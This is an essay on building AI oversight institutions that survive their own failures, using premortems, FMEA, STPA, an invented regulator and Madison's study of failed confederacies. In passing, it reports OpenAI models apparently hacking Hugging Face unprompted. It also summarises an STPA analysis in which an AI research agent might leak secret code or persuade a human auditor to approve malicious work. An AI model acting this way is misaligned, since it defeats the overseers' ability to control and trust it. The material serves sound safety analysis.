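# Designing Institutions for Advanced AI to Withstand Their Own Failures

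## Why institutions for advanced AI need plans for their own failure

An institution is a lasting set of rules and offices that assigns authority, such as a constitution, government agency, treaty body or company board. In recent years, governments and companies have been building new institutions to govern advanced artificial intelligence. These institutions test AI models, collect accident reports and, in some proposals, decide whether a company may train or release a model. Most of the debate about them concerns what they should demand of AI developers. A narrower and much older question is how to design an institution so that it still serves its purpose, or at least does little harm, when part of it fails.

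A failure mode is a specific way in which an institution can stop doing its job or be turned against its purpose. For example, an agency may lose its best engineers to the companies it inspects, or a president may use it to punish a firm whose owner backs the opposition. Designers prepare for such events with contingency provisions, which are rules written in advance that specify who may do what if a stated event occurs. Company bylaws, for instance, may name an acting chair in case the chair dies. Such a rule is useful mostly because people can agree on it before they know whom it will favor. If they waited until the chair died, they would be fighting over the rule and the succession at once.

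Writing these rules is hard for any institution. It is harder for one that governs frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because its designers do not know what it will be governing in five years.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Champagne producers cannot predict which bottles will burst in the cellar, but a nearly constant share do, so producers treat breakage as a cost like labor and pass it on to the customer. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, paired this example with fire insurance. Nobody knows whether a particular building will burn, but an insurer that covers enough buildings can turn the losses into a fixed charge. Knight reserved "risk" for cases like these, in which people can measure the probabilities, and used "uncertainty" for cases in which they cannot.

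Knight's example of uncertainty was a manufacturer considering a factory extension. The manufacturer makes an estimate and may even put a number on how far to trust it. That number looks like a probability, but it isn't based on a table of similar cases, because the decision is nearly unique. Knight admitted that the difference between this kind of number and a probability based on similar cases is one of degree. Someone could look up what share of past factory extensions succeeded, but he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the answer.

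Deep uncertainty goes further than Knight's uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research institute RAND, used the term for situations in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: how the main forces at work affect one another, how likely the possible values of the key unknowns are, and how to value the outcomes. Its test case was economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. People disagree about how closely growth and pollution are linked, there are no agreed odds for how fast cleaner technology will weaken that link, and a citizen of a poor country may rank the same future differently from a citizen of a rich one. Knight's manufacturer faces less uncertainty, since he knows what a factory does and that he wants a profit.

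Lempert and colleagues warned that a policy designed around a single best guess about the future may fail if something unexpected happens. Their example was the sudden and peaceful end of the Cold War, which forecasters had missed.

*Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence* (Bun, 2023), a student commentary on New Zealand's AI policy, uses "radical uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can know even the possible outcomes. "Deep uncertainty" covers these cases and also a situation more common in politics, where several people each believe they know the possible outcomes but contradict one another.

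### Why advanced AI is a case of deep uncertainty

Forecasts made in 2026 show how much informed people disagree about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If so, the median expert put a 25 percent chance on its arriving by 2039, 50 percent by 2050, and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying these answers gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40 percent chance of no AGI by 2065.

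Other forecasters expect drastic change within about two years. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project reported that its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had pushed their dates back during 2025, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), so both forecasters reversed direction within a year.

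The world could reach the automated coder long before AGI as the panel defined it, so the gap of more than twenty years between the medians overstates how much forecasters disagree. Much of the disagreement is real, though, because they also differ on how quickly automated programming would lead to everything else.

The probabilities these people gave do not make AI a case of risk in Knight's sense. Knight's manufacturer could calculate his odds by counting past breakages, but there are no earlier AGIs to count, so even a careful forecaster's percentage expresses a belief rather than an observed frequency. When two careful forecasters differ by decades, a legislator has no agreed way to decide which forecast to write the law for.

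Short-range forecasts are a better test because they can be checked soon. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8 METR, the organization that runs this test, added a preview of Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, which scored 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the growth that the experts expected by December had occurred in under three weeks.

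The panel disagreed about the size of AI's effects as well as the date. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a 24 percent chance that it would matter as much as agriculture, and an 11 percent chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. Experts were also more optimistic than the public, with 57.5 percent expecting AI's effect on the United States over twenty years to be positive, compared with 42 percent of the public. An agency that answers to voters but takes its advice from experts will face that disagreement from the start.

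The forecasts failed because researchers cannot reliably predict what an AI model will be able to do. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) points out that a model's average prediction error falls along a smooth, predictable curve as developers add data, computing power and model size, but that its abilities at a given point on the curve are much harder to predict. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, which was built much like its predecessors but larger, turned out to be able to learn a new task from a few examples. Later, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted that the problems in a test called FrontierMath would be too hard for AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2 percent of them, but OpenAI's o3 model soon solved over 25 percent.

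Some of this suddenness may come from the tests. A test that gives no credit for a nearly correct proof will show no progress for a long time and then a jump, even if the model improved steadily. This distinction helps regulators little, because they also see only what their tests can detect.

Law changes more slowly than AI. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before chatbots had made general-purpose models famous, and legislators later scrambled to make it cover them, as the think tank CSIS recounts in *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Act entered into force in August 2024. In the United States, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier AI, on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after publishing a discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* called that fast for Congress on any subject. Yet *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported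 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Laws can also take time to come into force after they pass. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note that most measures in a stricter proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would not take effect for 18 months. According to Kolt and colleagues, the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. If that pace held, it would grow eight- to elevenfold in those 18 months.

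Legislators' attention also lags behind AI's abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how prominent Trump administration officials dismissed concerns about AI and national security for months, then changed their tone after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff writes that he is still far from an expert after four years of consulting experts, and that he is not sure everyone in Congress has been consulting them.

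Faster law is not always better. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, discusses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence dilemma: a government that acts early may lock in a weak or badly aimed rule, while one that waits for evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Xavier adds that the OECD's scenarios for AI in 2030 range from a plateau to acceleration, and that the OECD does not assign them odds.

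Kolt and colleagues lean toward acting early, and they compare the decision to closing a border in a pandemic. A closure works best early, when officials know least about the disease, and may be useless by the time they understand it. The comparison works well for harms that spread, but less well for harms that a government can take its time to reverse.

A contingency provision eases the dilemma somewhat, because the legislature can authorize a measure now that an agency may use only if certain evidence appears. The legislature still has to guess which evidence to name. Someone must also build the means to carry out the measure in advance, because, according to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, the tools for a crisis must exist long before it begins.

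### The AI system's failure and its governor's failure

People who discuss AI safety often conflate how an AI system might fail with how the institution overseeing it might fail. In July 2026, members of Congress proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. They cited a case in which OpenAI's models had, inadvertently and on their own, hacked the AI startup Hugging Face (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The bill responds to the danger of AI systems failing, but the department might fail too. It might learn of the next hack too late, shut down the wrong system, or declare a company's system catastrophically dangerous because the company had angered the White House.

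The subject here is the second question, which the familiar lists of AI dangers do little to answer. Xavier reports that the safety report groups these dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as lost jobs or concentrated power. An agency could study all of them closely while its own director's post was vacant.

An AI model and the institution overseeing it can fail separately. As a favor to a competitor, officials may block a model that behaves perfectly. In another case, a model may go badly wrong, but the agency overseeing it notices within the hour and stops it. Better testing methods help with model failures, while institutional failures call for rules about who decides, who can overrule them, and what happens if nobody does.

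A shortage of staff alone can make oversight fail while it still appears to work. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), examined a proposed testing requirement that would rely on CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards and testing. It concluded that the requirement would bind only in proportion to the center's capacity, and would have real force only once the center had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Without them, a company could comply fully with the law, and the public could believe that someone had checked the model, even though no one had checked it properly.

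Stronger AI laws make it more important to plan for the failure of the agencies that enforce them. When Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI Act outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she said that Americans' safety should never depend on a company's promise. That is a reasonable aim, but a law that achieves it makes people's safety depend on a government agency instead. The agency's designers then owe the public an explanation of what happens when the agency fails.

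### An example agency

An invented regulator, called the example agency here, makes the design problem concrete. It resembles the regulators that members of the US Congress proposed in three bills in late 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, each bill would give the government power to block dangerous models.

The example agency exists to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier AI, including loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A single director runs it for a five-year term. The head of government nominates the director, the legislature confirms the choice, and the head of government may dismiss the director early only for misconduct or neglect of duty. The agency has 250 staff. About half are engineers and scientists who test models, and the rest are inspectors, lawyers and analysts.

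A company must notify the agency before it trains a model above a size set by law, and again before it releases one. The agency may demand records and access to the model. It may delay the training or release for up to 90 days while it runs tests, and may block either if the director finds in writing that the danger is unacceptable. It can fine a company that disobeys.

The agency gets its information from the companies' notices and accident reports, its own tests, inspectors it has posted inside the largest developers, employees who come forward, and the intelligence services. Much of this information passes through the companies first.

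The agency answers to the legislature and the courts. The legislature votes on the agency's budget every year and can amend or repeal its statute by a simple majority. A company may appeal any order in court, and a judge may suspend the order during the case.

The arrangement works well enough on an ordinary day. A developer gives notice of a release, and the engineers find that the model helps too readily with attacks on power grids. The director delays the release, a judge upholds the delay on appeal, and the developer fixes the fault. But suppose the director resigned the week before and the legislature has not confirmed a successor. The first version of the statute has no contingency provisions, so it does not say who may sign the order to delay the release.

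Designers plan for an agency's failure in several steps. They first list the ways the agency could fail and study how earlier constitution-makers dealt with similar risks. They then choose which failures to prepare for, without reliable probabilities to guide them. Next, they write the conditions that bring each provision into effect, the emergency powers and the limits on those powers, and check that no single event can disable several safeguards at once. After that, they decide how the whole arrangement may change, expire or break down. Finally, they test it in exercises and return to any step the exercises show they got wrong.

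## Listing the ways an institution could fail

If the people drafting an institution just ask each other what might go wrong, they will mostly hear worries they already share. Project managers and safety engineers use more orderly procedures, three of which work for institutions with little change: the premortem, failure mode and effects analysis, and system-theoretic process analysis. Designers can also study what happened to similar institutions, as James Madison did with failed confederacies before he helped draft the US Constitution.

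### The premortem

In a premortem, people who have just heard a plan imagine that it has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method with his colleagues, and *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes everyone writes alone, listing every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally keep quiet about. The leader then goes around the room, starting with the project manager, and each person reads out a reason that nobody has given yet, until the lists run out. Afterwards the project manager reviews the reasons, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

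The method is meant to reveal what people know but don't say. Klein describes a session on software for military air-campaign planners. Someone who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. At another company, an executive asked to imagine that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed wrote that interest had faded when the chief executive retired. Public agencies can lose their sponsors in the same way.

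Suppose the people drafting the example agency's statute hold a premortem with a model tester, a former regulator, a lawyer who has worked for AI developers and a former judge. The leader asks them to imagine that five years have passed and a model the agency cleared has just shut down hospitals in several cities, and to write down what went wrong. The tester writes that the best engineers left for the developers in the second year. The former regulator writes that the inspectors posted inside those companies made friends there and stopped filing unwelcome reports. The lawyer writes that a client split one training run into two, each small enough to escape the duty to notify. The former judge writes that a court suspended the agency's order because the agency would not disclose the secret evidence behind it.

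The group should then repeat the exercise with a different ending, in which the head of government used a well-staffed, well-funded agency to ruin a company whose owner backed the opposition. People explain the failure they are given, so a group that imagines only a weak agency will think of few reasons why a strong one might be dangerous.

Advocates of the premortem often cite a figure of 30 percent. Klein wrote, citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, that imagining that an outcome has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. *The premortem*, a review chapter on the method, points out that the study's participants gave about 30 percent more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons,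 so the figure does not show that people became better at identifying the correct ones.

In *The premortem* (2010), Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students assess, under five conditions, a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a university's request that everyone change their email password within five days. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups did no better or worse than people working alone, although a sample that small could easily hide a difference.

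These experiments show that the premortem makes people less sure of a plan. That is useful when the plan is bad, but a designer also needs to know whether the method helps people find the right problems. The best evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, also described in *The premortem*. They split 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. The scenario came from a real case, so the researchers knew which risks the original planners had missed. Judges scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and they were better at finding the ones missed in the real case.

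Premortems also have some support from field experience. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and strongly favored the technique. The reviewers were practitioners who chose to study it because people at the site already thought highly of it.

Finding a problem does not mean that anyone will fix it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, a team found 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, yet few teams simplified their designs. Legislative drafters who learn that their bill is too complicated may be similarly tempted to add a clause addressing the problem rather than simplify the bill.

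In government, listing the ways a plan could fail can itself cause trouble. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, recommend premortems after using them on US defense strategies. Miller led an outside team that reviewed a couple of dozen military concepts between 2002 and 2007, and the team learned something new from every premortem. But they warn that opponents inside the government may quote the results against the plan, that someone may leak them to the press or Congress, and that participants may use the exercise to delay or weaken the plan. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.

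The designers of a public agency can't really keep their list of possible failures to themselves. They need it on paper to draft from, and legislators voting on an odd-looking clause will want to know which failure it is meant to prevent. Publishing the list is a risk, since it could also help someone who wants to break the agency. Lawyers at Germany's Thuringia Project worked out how an authoritarian party could exploit a state's own laws, and they published their findings anyway. A reasonable compromise is to publish the failure modes but not the names of the people who suggested them. Even then, the bill's opponents are likely to read the list aloud in the debate.

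### Ranking failures by score

A good premortem might produce fifty failure modes, too many to write a provision for each. Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to rank the possible faults of a machine or a manufacturing process. For each part, they write down how it could fail and what would follow. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, where a 10 for detection means that nobody would notice the failure before it did harm. They multiply the three scores and deal with the failures that have the highest results first.

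For the example agency, three rows of the analysis might look like this. The scores are invented.

| Failure mode | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The industry captures the agency, which comes to serve the companies it regulates | 8 | 5 | 7 | 280 |
| The statute's definitions no longer fit the technology | 7 | 8 | 3 | 168 |
| A new government abolishes the agency | 9 | 4 | 2 | 72 |

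Abolition is the most severe of the three failures but ranks last, with a total score about a quarter of capture's. Its likelihood score is the lowest, but its detection score lowers its total more. The team gives abolition a 2 for detection because a legislature has to abolish an agency by a public vote, while capture is slow and hard to see from outside.

Early warning should lower a failure's rank only if someone can act on the warning. A factory inspector who spots a cracked part can throw it away, so a visible crack is less dangerous than a hidden one. The director of the example agency can see the vote coming for months but has no power to stop it.

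Multiplying the scores is doubtful even where detection does help. The scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and the product is meaningful only if it is. Each extra point on the Richter scale means ten times as much ground motion. If each extra point of severity likewise meant ten times as much harm, abolition would come first, with more than twice the total for capture, even though the team had not changed its mind about which failure was worse, more likely or harder to see.

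Multiplying also gives a one-point disagreement more weight when the score in dispute is low. Raising abolition's detection score from 2 to 3 increases its total by half, from 72 to 108, while raising its severity from 9 to 10 increases the total only to 80. Very different failures can also get the same total. A clerical slip with a severity of 2, a likelihood of 4 and a detection score of 9 comes to 72, the same as abolition of the agency.

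The likelihood column is hard to fill in because nobody has a record of past AI regulators from which to count how often each failure occurs. A 5 in that column is therefore a judgment, like the estimate of Knight's manufacturer.

Engineers have several ways around these problems. The simplest is to look at severity first and require a plan for any failure that scores 9 or 10, whatever its total. Under that rule, abolition goes to the top of the designers' agenda. Another is to replace the product with a table that assigns each combination of scores a high, medium or low priority. The American and German car industries adopted such a table in their joint handbook in 2019. Where a team has real quantities, such as the number of days an outage would last, it can use those instead of ranks. A team that keeps the product should at least vary the scores and see whether the order holds. It doesn't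 hold very well in the table above, where taking one point off the likelihood of capture and two off its detection score lowers its total to 160, below that of outdated definitions.

With these repairs, FMEA is still useful for making people state their opinions. If the agency's lawyer rates the likelihood of capture at 3 and a former inspector rates it at 8, the argument that follows will probably be more useful than the average of their scores.

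### Failures between offices

FMEA teams consider failures one row at a time, but the failures of an institution often cause one another. A captured agency has little reason to ask the legislature for better definitions, and an agency that fears abolition may go easy on companies with friends in government. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) criticizes FMEA and similar methods on these grounds, arguing that people cannot fully understand a complex system by studying its parts separately, because some of its behavior comes from how the parts interact.

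Mylius proposes system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead, a method that engineers already use in aviation, rail and the car industry. It has four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, and the hazards, which are conditions that would lead to a loss if circumstances were bad enough.
2. They draw the control structure, a chart of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back.
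3. They take each kind of order, called a control action, and look for ways in which it could be unsafe. Someone may fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time.
4. They write loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe control action might happen.

Mylius tried this on a company that uses an AI agent in its own research. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent and fears that the agent will leak secret code. One control action was the safety team's order to shut the agent down. The team might fail to give the order during a leak, give it when there was no leak, give it late, or keep the agent off long after dealing with the problem.

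Mylius wrote a scenario to explain how an order could come late. The team detects an attempted leak but lets the agent finish an urgent project under closer watch, because the research managers want their results and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. The order is late even though no component breaks. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve malicious work. This requires both a way for the agent to reach the auditor and an auditor who can be persuaded, and an analyst who studied only one of these might see nothing wrong.

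The trial showed that STPA can find plausible causes of failure, but not that it is better than the alternatives. Mylius compared the results with a published sketch of a safety argument for the same setup, which its writers had not meant to be complete, and acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A pilot at Google provides a little evidence from practice. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in existing services, and the company concluded that doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

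An agency differs from a computer service, but Mylius suggests widening the analysis to include regulators, incident reporting centers and the companies that supply computing power. Investigators have used a related method, which works backward from a disaster, to study the Fukushima nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crisis, both of which involved regulators.

For the example agency, the designers might start with three losses: a catastrophe caused by a model that the agency should have stopped, the ruin of a company that did nothing wrong, and public trust in safety checks that nobody carried out. In the control structure, the legislature, the head of government and the courts each have some power over the agency, the agency gives orders to the companies, and the companies control the models. Information mostly travels the other way, so legislators get much of what they know about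 the companies from the companies themselves.

Three control actions are enough to show how the next stage works.

| Control action | Nobody takes it | It does harm | It comes at the wrong time | It lasts too long or too short a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The director delays a release | The post is vacant, so nobody can sign | The director delays a harmless model as a favor to a rival | The order arrives after the company has put the model online | The 90 days run out before the engineers finish testing |
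| A judge suspends an order | The judge leaves a vindictive order in force | The judge suspends a sound order because the evidence is too technical to follow | The ruling comes after the company has gone bankrupt | The suspension lasts through years of appeals |
| The legislature votes the budget | Deadlock leaves the agency without money | Legislators cut the budget to punish a decision they disliked | The money arrives after the testers have left | Funding for one year at a time puts off people who want a secure job |

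The designers then look for the causes behind each cell. In one scenario for the delay that runs out too soon, a company gives notice on time and hands over everything the agency requests. The engineers follow their test plan, which takes 110 days because this model can do far more than the models they wrote it for. On day 90 the director has no proof of danger, so he or she cannot make the written finding the law requires for a block. The law allows no second delay. The company releases the partly tested model the next morning without breaking any rule. Because every office did its job, a team that checked the agency office by office for failures could easily have missed this scenario.

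A controller can also have a false picture of what it controls, which STPA analysts call a flawed process model. The example agency checks models before training and again before release, and its staff may come to think of the time in between as safe. But a company can use a finished model internally for months before releasing it, and the agent that worried Mylius was being used this way.

STPA depends heavily on the quality of the chart. An official chart will show that the head of government can dismiss the director only for cause, but it will omit a call from the head of government's chief of staff asking when a certain investigation will be over. Designers have to add such channels themselves. They also need to include the legislature and the courts, because they will miss those bodies' mistakes if they chart only the agency.

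The method also creates a lot of paperwork. Three control actions gave twelve cells here, and a working agency has dozens of such actions. Mylius recommends recording which hazards each unsafe action could lead to, so that analysts can begin with those that could cause the worst loss. Some critics find the method too subjective, but Mylius replies that expert judgment may be the best available guide where data are sparse and the harm could be severe.

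### What happened to similar bodies

The methods described so far rely on imagination, but designers can check the results against what happened to earlier institutions. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute paper, bases most of its design for a new research institution on the troubles of earlier ones. The institution would have fourteen resident scholars and about $12 million a year to study how AI companies and governments compete and which rules work.

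One of the cases is the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology to evaluate and test AI systems. Its budget was $10 million, which Wallsten calls chronically inadequate. In June 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the Commerce Secretary called its earlier mission "censorship". Wallsten concludes that a new government body is politically fragile, so he puts the proposed institution outside government.

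Wallsten may overstate this change in calling it a complete transformation from safety to deregulation. The paper's own inventory lists CAISI's current work as setting standards and identifying risks, and a later proposal for mandatory testing would rely on the center. Wallsten likens the change to the British government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but the British case seems much milder, since that institute had £100 million and, according to the inventory, tested at least sixteen models before their release.

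Even on a milder reading, the American case adds a failure that the example agency's FMEA table missed. The table had a row for a government that abolishes the agency, but none for a government that keeps it and changes its purpose. That failure is harder to notice because the staff, the building and most of the budget may stay in place. The agency has some protection because its purpose is written in a statute, so a minister cannot change it by renaming the office, although a simple majority in the legislature could amend the statute.

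Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, an influential research group on the long-term risks of AI, closed in April 2024 after the university's philosophy faculty stopped it from raising funds in 2020 and declined to renew staff contracts in 2023. Wallsten argues that an interdisciplinary center with outside money and a high public profile did not fit a structure built for managing professors and degree programs, and so would give the new institution its own board. According to the inventory, some accounts also attribute the closure to controversies around the institute's director. If those accounts are right, a separate board would have solved only part of the problem, since a board can be just as slow to deal with a troublesome founder. Designers who copy a remedy from a past failure are also relying on an explanation of that failure, which may be incomplete.

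Concerns about funding explain several of the other design choices. Wallsten finds that bodies funded by the industry, such as the Partnership on AI, drift toward statements that everyone can accept, and that a body with a single donor can fail when that donor leaves. The proposal is for AI companies to give $250 million once and irrevocably, without receiving board seats or a veto. A precedent is the irrevocable $280 million trust that funds the board reviewing Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

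A survey of failures alone would mislead, because some bodies with the same features survive. Wallsten includes one survivor, the Santa Fe Institute, a private research center that has lasted four decades in roughly the form proposed. Its finances are still sobering. Its founders hoped for an endowment of $300 million, and it ran deficits in 2022 and 2023.

Few of these remedies would suit the example agency. A research institute can escape politics by leaving the government, because it only publishes. A regulator that can forbid a company to release a product needs legal authority, and voters would have good reason to object if it had a large private endowment and answered to no one they elected. The list of failures still applies to the agency, as does Wallsten's observation that government bodies are easy to destroy when they are new and almost impossible to reform or close once they are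 established. The designers have to protect the agency in its first years without making it permanent.

### Signs of a poor list

Designers can't know that a list is complete, but they can often tell that it is poor. One sign is that every threat comes from outside, such as hackers, hostile companies or a new government. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) found in *Problems with Premortems* that premortems can push people in this direction. In three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all, people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who first imagined failing became less overconfident, especially compared with people who imagined succeeding, but they were also more inclined to blame things they couldn't control, such as luck or the weather. They did no more than the others to improve their results.

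These were individuals thinking about their own performance, and a committee planning an agency may behave differently. But the remedy is easy enough to use anyway. After the first round, the leader of a premortem can ask for a second list of only the failures that the agency's own people caused.

Inside failures are easy to overlook partly because they can look like success. Wallsten observes that institutions tend to drift toward what they can measure, citing national AI safety institutes, which test models because testing is measurable. About half of the example agency's staff test models. The agency could complete more tests every year and report the figure to the legislature without ever examining the danger that mattered.

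A list can also draw too heavily on recent news. People who drew up a list in July 2026, when members of Congress were citing the Hugging Face hack, would naturally have filled it with hacking and slow detection. Designers can check for this by crossing out every entry that resembles the latest incident. If little remains, they should go back to the control structure to find orders that have not yet gone wrong in public.

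The hardest omissions to notice in such a list are the failures its writers would cause themselves. Legislative staff will readily write that the industry may capture the agency, but they are less likely to write that legislators may deprive it of funding after a decision that eliminates jobs in their districts. Lawyers for the head of government are unlikely to suggest that he or she might use the agency against a rival. An AI company invited to comment will probably describe overreach and delay at length and leave out its habit of hiring the agency's engineers.

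The designers can check for this by using the control structure to identify every office with power over the agency, then looking in the list for at least one failure caused by each office and company. If the legislature's staff wrote the list and it includes no failure by the legislature, someone else should write the next draft.

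## How the drafters of the US Constitution planned for failure

In the year before the Constitutional Convention met in Philadelphia in May 1787, James Madison, a Virginia politician who had served in Congress, made one list of the failures of earlier leagues of states and another of the failures of the United States. The thirteen states were then joined under the Articles of Confederation, an agreement in force since 1781. Congress could ask the states for money and soldiers, in requests called requisitions, but it could not make them comply.

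Madison's lists of failures survive, along with his notes of the Convention's debates and the essays he and others wrote to defend the Constitution. Readers can therefore trace a failure from the lists to the clause meant to prevent it, then see how that clause performed over two centuries.

### Madison's two lists

Madison made the first list in 1786, using books that Thomas Jefferson shipped from Europe, according to an introduction to *Notes on Ancient and Modern Confederacies*. The notes, printed in volume 2 of *The Writings of James Madison*, cover the Lycian, Amphictyonic and Achaean leagues of the ancient world and the Swiss, Dutch and German confederacies, which still existed. For most of them, Madison recorded who belonged, what the central body could do and, under the heading "Vices of the Constitution", what went wrong.

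Similar failures occurred in several leagues. In the Amphictyonic council, deputies from the strongest Greek cities intimidated and corrupted those from the weaker ones, and Athens and Sparta remained members while at war with each other. The German assembly had a rule for collecting each member's contribution, but enforcing it against a powerful member was delicate. The Swiss cantons had so little authority over one another that a treaty of 1683 made the Duke of Savoy mediator of their disputes, with the right to use force.

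The Dutch case was the most useful. Seven provinces had to agree unanimously on war, peace and taxes, and each consulted its own cities first. France could therefore win over a single province or city and delay a treaty for a year, as it did in 1726. Special assemblies tried to fix this four times between 1584 and 1717 and failed each time. When the matter was urgent, the Dutch broke the unanimity rule, as they did in 1648 when they made peace without the consent of the province of Zealand.

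Madison also asked why such a badly designed union had lasted. One of his sources credited hatred of the Austrian royal house. Another credited the Stadtholder, a hereditary prince with immense powers who pushed the provinces into agreement. The people had guarded their liberty too closely to trust their own representatives, yet they had surrendered it to a prince. Ward (2021), in *James Madison on Federalism circa 1786-87*, argues that Madison concluded from this that a union needs a national institution with influence inside every member, and that Americans would have to find one that was not hereditary.

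The evidence behind these notes was thin. Madison relied heavily on a French encyclopedia, and he wrote himself a reminder to check whether Thucydides or Xenophon mentioned the Amphictyonic council's authority to keep the peace. Even so, in *The Federalist Papers, No. 18*, Madison and Hamilton told New York's voters that the council offered a "very instructive analogy" to the American Confederation. Historians now regard the council mainly as a religious body.

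Madison had better evidence for the second list, because he had seen most of the problems himself. He wrote it, *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, in April 1787 under twelve headings, the last of which he left empty. The first five concern the states' conduct: they ignored requisitions, took over federal powers, broke treaties, passed laws that hurt one another's trade, and failed to act together in their common interest. The next three concern gaps in the Articles, which gave states no help against rebellion, provided no way to enforce federal law, and had been approved in several states only by the legislature. The last four concern the states' own laws, which were too numerous, too changeable, unjust and weak. Ward sorts the defects into things the states failed to do, things they should not have done, and benefits that nobody could obtain without a national government.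 His categories fit the first five headings better than the rest.

Madison thought the Articles of Confederation relied too much on the states' good faith, and he gave three reasons why that good faith would always fail. Any federal measure burdens some states more than others. Local politicians exaggerate the difference, or invent one. Finally, a state willing to comply may hold back because it doubts that the others will, which can ruin a union even if every member is honest.

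Madison, who had sat in both Congress and the Virginia legislature, wrote that people seek such seats out of ambition and self-interest more often than for the public good. He thought voters were an even more serious cause of unjust laws, since a majority with a common interest has little reason to respect anyone else's rights.

### From failures to clauses

Madison first thought the union should use force to collect unpaid requisitions from the states. The Virginia Plan, the draft the Convention started from, let the union use its troops against a state that failed in its duty. Two days after Virginia's governor introduced the plan, Madison asked the delegates to set that clause aside, saying that an attack on a state would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment. The Convention instead let Congress tax people directly, so that it no longer needed the states to pay. This was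 probably the drafters' clearest success. By the mid-1790s the new government was collecting customs duties and paying interest on the war debt.

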